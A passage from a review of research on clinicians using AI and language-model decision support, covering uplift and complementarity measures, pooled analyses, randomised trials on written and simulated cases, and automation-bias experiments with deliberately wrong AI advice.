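| Uplift | +9 points | −1.5 points |

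With the accurate AI, the clinicians gain 24 right answers and lose 6. Their uplift is 9 points, but they finish 1 point below the AI's 80%. The ceiling is 180 cases, or 90%, which they would reach if they chose the right answer whenever either their own answer or the AI's was right.

The ceiling depends on how far the clinicians' errors overlap with the AI's. If the AI were right in all 140 cases that the clinicians got right and in 20 others, its accuracy would still be 80%, but the ceiling would be 160 cases. Clinicians choosing between the two answers could then do no better than the AI, whatever the interface.

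The clinicians in the example also handle the advice sensibly. They accept the AI's correct answer more often than they reject it (24 times against 16) and reject its wrong answer more often than they accept it (14 times against 6), which researchers often call appropriate reliance. They still do worse than the AI alone, because only 14 of their 30 rejections are right. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians change their answer only when they disagree with it, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when clinicians reject more wrong answers than correct ones.

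The researchers found no complementarity in four of their seven studies, because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the clinicians' rejections of its advice were more often wrong than right. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage clinicians from correcting it. The counts fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that an AI that is nearly always right leaves clinicians few errors to correct and many chances to reject good advice by mistake.

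Harmful switches sound rare or common depending on the denominator. The 6 harmful switches with the accurate AI are:

- 3% of all 200 cases
- 4.3% of the 140 first answers that were right
- 30% of the 20 cases in which only the clinician was right

A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how many patients such switches would affect. The last figure describes how clinicians behave when they have the right answer and the AI contradicts it, so it is the best for comparing interfaces tested with different AIs. In a pathology experiment described later, the automation bias rate was 7%. Readers need to know what that 7% is a share of before they can compare it with another study's rate.

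A low rate of harmful switches does not by itself show that an interface works well, because clinicians who ignore the AI completely will make no harmful switches. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians reading heart tracings gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where only they were right, compared with 36% for endoscopists. But the endoscopists also accepted the AI's correction in 77% of the cases where only the AI was right, compared with 41% for the clinicians reading heart tracings.

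With the poor AI in the table, the clinicians switch at the same rates as before and end up worse off than without it. The reason is in the formula for uplift:

uplift = (helpful switch rate × share of cases where only the AI is right) − (harmful switch rate × share of cases where only the clinician is right)

The accurate AI changes clinicians' accuracy by 0.6 × 20% − 0.3 × 10% = 9 percentage points. The poor one changes it by 0.6 × 15% − 0.3 × 35% = −1.5 percentage points. At these switching rates, the AI helps only if the number of cases where it alone is right is more than half the number where the clinician alone is right.

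Uplift therefore depends on how often the AI errs, as well as on the interface. If researchers plant errors in the AI's advice in half the cases to see how clinicians react, the overall loss of accuracy does not predict what would happen with an AI that is wrong in one case in twenty. The switching rates apply better to real use, though not perfectly. Clinicians who keep seeing mistakes may become warier, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's.

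An average over all cases also does not show how few decisions the advice affects. With the accurate AI, clinicians changed 30 of their 200 answers. Of those 30, 6 were right before the advice and 24 after it, a gain of 60 percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi call such decisions "yielding" and recommend estimating the effect on them separately. This effect equals the overall effect divided by the share of decisions that the advice changed, here 9 percentage points divided by 15%, or 60 percentage points, provided that clinicians never move away from an answer because the AI recommended it.

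### Why a revised answer needs a control group

Researchers can directly count how often clinicians switch answers only if the clinicians answer each case twice, before and after seeing the AI's output. This design needs fewer participants because each clinician serves as their own comparison. But by the second answer, clinicians have also had more time, another look at the case and an invitation to reconsider, any of which might improve the answer without the AI.

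In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Anthropic's LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. A second look at the cases probably would not raise accuracy by about 25 points on its own, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the advice.

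One of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies suggests that clinicians' answers can improve after AI advice for reasons other than copying it. Clinicians rated the severity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, from endoscopy videos, and they gave 70 more right answers after the advice than before. In 52 cases they reached the right answer although both their first answer and the AI's were wrong, and in 15 they abandoned a right answer that the AI shared. Together, these cases account for a net 37 of the 70 additional right answers. The clinicians may have corrected themselves on a second look, or they may have settled on a third answer after seeing that the AI disagreed with them. In the study of heart tracings, however, only one change was of either kind.

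The remedy is a randomised control group that gets the same extra time and the same invitation to revise, but no AI advice. The effect of the advice is then:

effect of advice = improvement with advice − improvement with extra time alone

If a second look alone raised the clinicians in the worked example from 140 right answers to 146, only 12 of their 18 extra right answers would be due to the AI, and the uplift would be 6 points, not 9. Some researchers instead randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the AI from the start. This also gives a fair estimate of uplift if both groups have the same time, but researchers cannot tell which answers the AI changed.

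### What the pooled evidence shows

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. To combine scores on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

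On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is uplift, but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

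An experiment they describe shows the same contrast with the interface and the AI's accuracy held constant. Participants detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73%. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with an AI that also scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The worked example points to another reason, which is that a weaker AI gives people fewer correct suggestions to reject.

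These averages do not reliably predict how any particular clinical tool will perform, because results varied enormously between experiments. The baseline is also slightly too demanding in small studies. The higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, so a combination that performs as well as the better partner can appear to perform worse.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier analysis with experiments on generative AI only, almost none of which it had included. They found 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

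AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 allowed an estimate of uplift. Smaller experiments also reported larger uplift, which can happen when journals publish mainly the successes. The size of both effects is therefore uncertain, but their direction is more credible because it was the same in two nearly separate sets of studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly found in pooled clinical evidence that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone.

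In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such results are too pessimistic because participants rarely get a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

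The human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study had directly compared giving feedback with withholding it, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even if feedback helps, clinicians often learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, so their conditions may resemble the experiments without it. The criticism of single-session studies holds either way, because a clinician who uses an AI every day may come to treat its advice differently.

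### Effects that change with repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that describe this change. Take the average quality of decisions on, say, the hundredth case, for clinicians with four different histories:

- Q(never): no AI on any case so far
- Q(new): AI for the first time on this case
- Q(always): AI on every case, including this one
- Q(removed): AI on every earlier case, but not on this one

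The table gives the formulas, with invented scores of 70%, 79%, 75% and 67% for the four histories in that order.

| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Q(always) − Q(never) | 75 − 70 = +5 points |
| Immediate | Q(new) − Q(never) | 79 − 70 = +9 points |
| Habituation | Q(always) − Q(new) | 75 − 79 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Q(removed) − Q(never) | 67 − 70 = −3 points |

The global effect is the uplift after sustained use, and it equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. In the example, the AI helps immediately, loses some of its benefit as clinicians get used to it, and leaves them worse at working without it. A trial that measured only the global effect would find a gain of 5 points but miss both the decline in benefit and the loss of unaided skill. If an AI instead did harm at first and helped later, that would suggest clinicians need practice before using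 it with patients.

A negative habituation effect could mean that clinicians have started to accept everything the AI suggests, or that they have grown tired of it and stopped reading its suggestions. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Switching rates would also help, since growing overreliance should raise the rate of harmful switches, while growing neglect should lower the rate of helpful ones.

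Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 tested whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the help stopped. In 21, participants did the task first without the AI and then with it, which is the design that most needs a control for extra time. An AI research tool searched for and screened the papers, and one person corrected the extracted data, so the counts may be slightly off.

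The way a trial assigns the AI can also distort its result. In 52 of the trials, each case was randomly assigned to be shown with or without the AI's advice, so clinicians saw the advice on only some of their cases and never became as used to it as they would in practice. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and constant use gradually makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that shows the advice on half the cases then underestimates the global effect by 6 percentage points. If clinicians instead become less willing to follow an AI that is usually right, the trial overestimates the benefit.

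In a proposed "stepped double wedge" trial, clinicians are randomly assigned to have the AI throughout, never have it, start using it at staggered times, or begin with it and lose it at staggered times. At any point in the trial, comparing clinicians who have just started using the AI with those who have not yet had it gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-standing users with those who have just started gives the habituation effect, and comparing those who have just lost the AI with those who never had it gives the skilling effect.

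The design needs many clinicians. A trial with five time points has ten different schedules, and each needs at least one clinician. In simulations where clinicians grew more inclined to agree with the AI, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 clinicians when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 participants. Wang and Baiocchi accept that a small trial interested only in the global effect may do better to give half the clinicians the AI throughout and the other half no AI.

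Physicians without the AI may also pick up opinions or habits by talking to colleagues who have it. Assigning whole clinics to each schedule would limit this but would require many clinics. The formulas also assume that the AI gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. But an LLM's answers depend on what the clinician types, which may change with practice. A habituation effect measured with an LLM would therefore combine changes in how clinicians judge its advice with changes in the advice they get.

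## Randomised trials on written cases: does access to a language model help?

The most direct test of an LLM as decision support is to give it to one group of physicians, withhold it from another, and score both on the same written cases. The results of such trials have ranged from no clear gain to a gain of more than 27 percentage points, and the trials also differed in their physicians, comparison groups and interfaces.

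### Diagnosis with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran the best-known trial at the end of 2023, with 50 physicians from three American academic medical centres. About half were fully qualified and the rest were residents, still training in their specialty. Nearly nine in ten worked in internal medicine. Half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT window, without training in how to prompt it. Both groups could also use Google and medical reference works, so the trial measured what GPT-4 added to the resources physicians already had.

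The vignettes came from a set of 105 used in a 1994 study of diagnostic software. All described real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The investigators picked six, avoiding extremely rare diseases and cases with few plausible answers. They also replaced giveaway terms. For example, "livedo reticularis", a skin pattern that points to a short list of diseases, became a "purple, red, lacy rash". Each physician had an hour and typically finished five cases.

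The median score per case was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

That lead attracted more attention than the main result, but less evidence supports it. The investigators refined a prompt over several attempts and then ran it three times on the six cases, which gave only 18 answers. Full answers also score higher on the rubric, so some of the lead may reflect thorough writing, which an LLM produces easily.

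### Management with the same chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues then turned from diagnosis to treatment and follow-up in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They randomly assigned 92 physicians to use GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone on five cases written by experts. Management questions often have several defensible answers, so the investigators built the rubrics through a Delphi process, in which experts give their views in rounds and revise them after seeing what the others think.

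According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the LLM group did better this time, scoring 6.5 percentage points higher (2.7 to 10.2). Its members also spent about two minutes more on each case, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the advice.

GPT-4 may help about as much with diagnosis as with management. The two estimates differ by 4.5 points, but combining their margins of error gives an interval for that difference of roughly −3 to 12, so the same true benefit, of perhaps 4 or 5 points, could easily have produced both results. The surgical review lists other possible reasons for the difference, namely the task, the information available, the scoring and the way physicians used the model.

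### Physicians trained to use an LLM

Chance cannot explain the next trial's result in the same way. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. All first took an AI course covering what LLMs can do and where they fail. The investigators then randomly gave half the physicians access to an LLM, while everyone kept their conventional resources. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and experts scored their reasoning on a rubric with the same elements as the one in the American diagnostic trial.

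Of the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (5.5 to 17.5).

Both groups took the course, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of LLM access among trained physicians. The paper presents it as evidence that physicians need AI education, but measuring the effect of training would have required a group of physicians who had the LLM without taking the course.

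### Advice during a simulated consultation

In each of these trials, physicians read a case that had already been written up. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to gather the facts themselves. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with a patient played by GPT-4o. The simulated patient answered only what the physician asked, allowed simple examinations, and refused scans and laboratory tests.

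A computer randomly assigned each physician consultation to take place with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, made by Medsys AI, transcribed the conversation and kept an updated list of possible diagnoses on the screen, with short reasons, questions to ask and examinations to perform, but never spoke. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. It had access only to the conversation, not to the underlying case, so it lacked any fact the physician had not asked about, though it might suggest the question.

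Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The first-listed diagnosis was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a 9.2-point difference that could be due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). The three-diagnosis measure favours an assistant that displays a list, since a physician can add a diagnosis from the list without much confidence in it. Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds (11%) longer.

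There are two reasons for caution about the size of the gain. The physicians could not consult other references in either condition, so the 12 points are the gain over working unaided, whereas the chatbot trials compared an LLM with Google and medical reference works. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI.

The software generated suggestions even when physicians could not see them, so the study could measure how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI on their own. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The 57% alone would overstate overreliance, probably because some cases mislead both people and software. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so Cusacovich and colleagues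 call it a possible sign of overreliance.

The counts for correct suggestions make that sign harder to dismiss. In the remaining consultations, physicians' first diagnosis matched the AI's correct one in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Displaying a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. These numbers are small and unadjusted, but they give little indication that the physicians could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. If they could not, the assistant helped because it was right more often than wrong.

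### Why did GPT-4 add so little in the diagnostic trial?

The later studies changed several things at once, which limits how well they can test the explanations for the first result.

| Study | Who prompted the AI | What the comparison group had | Gain with AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Physicians, untrained | Usual references | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | Physicians | Usual references | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
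| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | Physicians, after a course | Usual references and the same course | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Software, from the conversation | No references | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |

Of the possible explanations, Goh and colleagues discuss poor prompting at most length, because GPT-4 did so well with the prompt they had refined themselves. If this explanation is right, practised users should have gained more. Physicians who used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points, while the others lost half a point, but the intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap almost completely. The large gain among trained physicians in Pakistan also supports this explanation.

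A trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, also suggests that prompting matters. It used a standardised prompt. Students with an LLM named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and those without one in 32.4%. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users got it right and none of the others did. However, neither trial compared good prompting with bad, and even the trained physicians did much worse than the LLM alone, so prompting probably explains only part of the gap between physicians and the model.

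These two trials also suggest a possible explanation unrelated to prompts, which is that people who know less about the diseases in front of them have more to gain from software that supplies the knowledge. Without an LLM, the physicians in Pakistan scored 42.6% and the students got 32.4% of diagnoses right, whereas the American physicians scored 74%. The cases and graders differed, so these scores are not directly comparable. The explanation fits Sánchez's argument that gaps in knowledge matter about as much as biased thinking.

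A low starting point cannot fully explain the larger gain in Pakistan either. Access to GPT-4 closed about an eighth of the gap between the unaided physicians and the model in the American trial (2 points of 16), and about 70% in Pakistan (27.5 points of 39). The American fraction is very uncertain because both of its numbers have wide margins of error. But in a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, a custom system built for collaboration raised clinicians' accuracy from 75% to between 82% and 85%, with the AI alone at 90%. Those clinicians started from a similar level to the American physicians and closed between about half and two-thirds of the gap.

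It is unclear whether the physicians distrusted the model. All 22 surviving chat transcripts show them using it. The transcripts might also show whether physicians saw the right diagnosis and rejected it, but Goh and colleagues report only that they used the tool. The trial also can't show how often physicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after consulting the model, because they answered each case only once.

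Later evidence suggests that physicians do not usually distrust these tools outright. In Madrid, physicians gave a different first diagnosis in only 18% of the consultations where they could see a correct suggestion. The news site RheumNow describes a preprint by Knitza and colleagues on the diagnostic assistant Prof. Valmed, in which overreliance was substantial and underreliance uncommon. Physicians with the assistant took 94 seconds on average to reach a diagnosis, while those using their own resources took 206 seconds. Physicians were more confident than their accuracy justified, and their confidence rose further after they saw the assistant's output. The physicians studied in 2023 may have been warier because over a quarter of them had used the chatbot at most once.

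The remaining factor is the interface. With a chat window, the physician has to decide what to ask, type in the case, read a long reply and work out what it changes. Goh and colleagues suggest building tested prompts into clinical software, or having the chatbot point out findings that do not fit the physician's differential. The Madrid assistant and the collaborative system both took over some of this work, and clinicians did better with each. Neither study tested the same model in an ordinary chat window, so the improvement could instead come from the model, the cases or, in Madrid, the weak comparison group.

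Better evidence comes from experiments that hold the model constant and vary what the physician sees. In the radiology experiment described earlier, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw the LLM's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than the control group (−1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw its list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain is clear, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall. This supports the view that "access to an LLM" is too vague a description of what a trial tests.

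### Pooled results and the problem of size

The remaining explanation is that the diagnostic trial was too small. Judging that requires an estimate of the usual benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. LLM assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one.

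When planning their trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points. On that scale, a g of 0.20 is a gain of about 3 points, well inside their interval of −4 to 8. The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting such a gain is:

cases per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.20² × [1 + (5 − 1) × r]

The part before the square brackets gives about 390 cases. Each physician answers about five cases, and a good physician tends to do well on all of them. The brackets correct for this, with r as the correlation between one physician's scores. Goh and colleagues expected r to be between 0.05 and 0.15, which raises the requirement to between 470 and 630 cases, or roughly 95 to 125 physicians in each group. Their trial had 25 in each group, so it would usually miss a benefit of average size, and its result is only weak evidence against one.

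An average benefit of 3 points would still not bring physicians with an LLM up to the LLM's own score. The pooled effect is also smaller than the g of 0.53 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people working with generative AI across all fields. But Tretow and colleagues report that the benefit varied substantially and that the conditions for success remain unclear, so the average is a poor guide to how much any one tool will help. On the scale used above, the Pakistani gain would be about 1.7 standard deviations, more than eight times the pooled figure. The 43 effects also came from only 15 studies, and effects from the same study, often measured on the same physicians, provide less information than the same number of independent results.

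In a second pooled analysis with stricter criteria, Wang and colleagues searched four databases up to the same month and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. These measured such different outcomes that most comparisons rested on two or three studies. In the two that reported accuracy, clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the interval around this pooled risk ratio ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with either a large gain or a large loss in accuracy.

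Two other studies scored diagnosis or management on a composite scale and together showed a gain of 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1). The review's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The interval is this wide because two studies give almost no information about how much the effect varies from one setting to another, so it is not evidence that LLMs sometimes lower physicians' scores by 32 points.

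The three studies that measured time showed no overall difference, averaging 0.4 minutes more per case with the LLM (−4.2 to 5.0). About 70% of the variation among their results was beyond what chance would produce. This matches the individual trials, in which physicians using the LLM spent two minutes longer on management cases but showed no clear difference in time spent on diagnosis.

### What a written case leaves out

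A vignette starts after somebody has done much of the clinical work. As Goh and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in their cases, so the trial did not test interviewing or data collection. A vignette of the breathless woman would mention her knee operation, probably in the first lines. Both the physician and the LLM would then start with a fact that somebody in the emergency department has to think to ask about. This probably overstates the LLM's ability more than the physician's, because the LLM can use every word of a well-organised summary, while part of a physician's skill is producing one.

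Real records remove some of this selection. The commentary *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a study by O'Sullivan and colleagues in which nine general cardiologists assessed data from 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with and without an LLM. The cases had not been simplified into puzzles, but the cardiologists worked from written imaging results, so a colleague had already interpreted the scans.

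Simulated conversations let clinicians ask questions, which written cases do not, but they still differ from seeing a real patient. Cusacovich and colleagues report that their software could not reproduce several features of real consultations, including pain, anxiety, poor memory, body language and ambiguous findings on examination. The simulated patients also sometimes stepped out of role. An audit flagged 16 of the 260 consultations for problems of this kind, and excluding them barely changed the result.

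The choice of cases matters as much as their form. Researchers pick difficult cases because easy ones would not show a difference between the groups, but most patients in a family practice are not hard to diagnose. In Madrid, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. If those effects held in a clinic where 10% of cases were like the hardest quarter and 90% were like the easiest, the assistant would lower overall accuracy by about 2.8 points.

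The results by case difficulty probably exaggerate both the assistant's benefit on hard cases and its harm on easy ones. The researchers ranked the cases by how often unassisted physicians got them right, using only about three unassisted consultations per case, and then compared the assisted physicians with those same results. A case that two physicians missed through bad luck would count as hard, and physicians who saw it with help would then appear to benefit from the assistant. Even so, a gain measured on difficult cases is likely to shrink in routine practice, and wrong suggestions may do relatively more harm where physicians would have been right anyway.

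Working conditions in these trials also differ from those in clinical practice. Goh and colleagues paid physicians $100 to $200 to work through cases in a supervised session, and the Madrid physicians worked at home in a quiet room with a headset. Nobody interrupted them, no other patients were waiting, and missing a clot only lowered their rubric score by a few points. A physician who is responsible for a real patient might check the AI's answer more carefully, while one who is running three hours behind might accept it unread. A trial on written cases cannot show which effect is stronger.

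Most research on clinical LLMs shares these limits or has worse ones. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

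## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

Most trials on written cases included only the mistakes the model happened to make, and a good model makes few. If an AI errs on one case in twenty, and 50 physicians answer five cases each, they will see wrong advice only about a dozen times in total. These errors also tend to occur on hard cases, which many physicians would get wrong without help. When a physician and an AI both miss a rare disease, it is unclear whether the AI misled the physician or the physician would have missed the disease anyway.

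Experimenters can solve both problems with planted errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into the AI's advice. They choose how many errors to plant and can put them in easy cases as well as hard ones. If they also randomly assign clinicians to see right or wrong advice on the same case, any difference between the two groups' answers must be due to the advice or to chance.

A complete experiment would have a third group with no advice at all. With Q again standing for the average quality of decisions, the gap between right and wrong advice has two parts:

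Q(right advice) − Q(wrong advice) = [Q(right advice) − Q(no advice)] + [Q(no advice) − Q(wrong advice)]

The first bracket is the benefit of good advice and the second is the harm of bad advice. Without the third group, researchers can measure only their sum. Counting wrong answers also overstates the harm, because people make some of the same mistakes without AI advice, as Cusacovich and colleagues found in Madrid.

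### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next, and the supposed AI also suggested one. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, used for training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

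The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
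| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap was smaller among more experienced radiologists, but it did not disappear. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that rated the breast as more suspicious than it was. The 45.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five very experienced radiologists.

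The 60-point difference in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy probably reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from right ones. If the same radiologists would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time alone, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. The comparison does not include their unaided accuracy, so the two effects cannot be separated.

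The radiologists also rejected many correct suggestions. In the main set, 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong, so the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. When the table's results are weighted by these counts, the inexperienced radiologists chose correctly about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

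Wrong AI advice may mislead clinicians partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When this happened, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These errors of omission may have come more from failing to gather the evidence than from weighing it badly.

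### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by it. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with conventional resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

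*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the vignettes, in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the case. A physician could have caught the error by checking the advice against the vignette.

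Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning with a rubric. The group whose advice included planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the group with accurate advice averaged 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the advice that included errors and 90.5% with the accurate advice.

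These averages include cases with flawed advice and cases with accurate advice. If the planted errors did not affect answers to the three cases with accurate advice, the loss on each flawed case was about twice as large, at 23 to 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Among those who did, the loss per flawed case would then be roughly 33 to 40 points. But a physician who notices one invented test result may also doubt accurate advice, in which case some of the loss came from relying too little on the three correct recommendations.

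Both groups had the AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In the earlier Pakistani trial of trained physicians, those without an LLM scored 42.6% on a similar rubric, while physicians here scored 73.3% with errors in half the recommendations. The two trials may have differed in the difficulty of their cases and the strictness of their graders, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a gap of 30 points makes it plausible that these physicians did better with three good recommendations and three bad ones than they would have with none.

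Wrong advice can be worse than none on individual cases. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' unaided accuracy in a study of biased chest X-ray models, and Bihorac reports that accuracy fell when the clinicians saw the biased predictions. She also points out that everyone in Qazi's trial took the training course, so its result does not show that training is useless.

### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

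Physicians in these experiments had little opportunity to discover that the AI was unreliable. In practice, they might learn this from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's true effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

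| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

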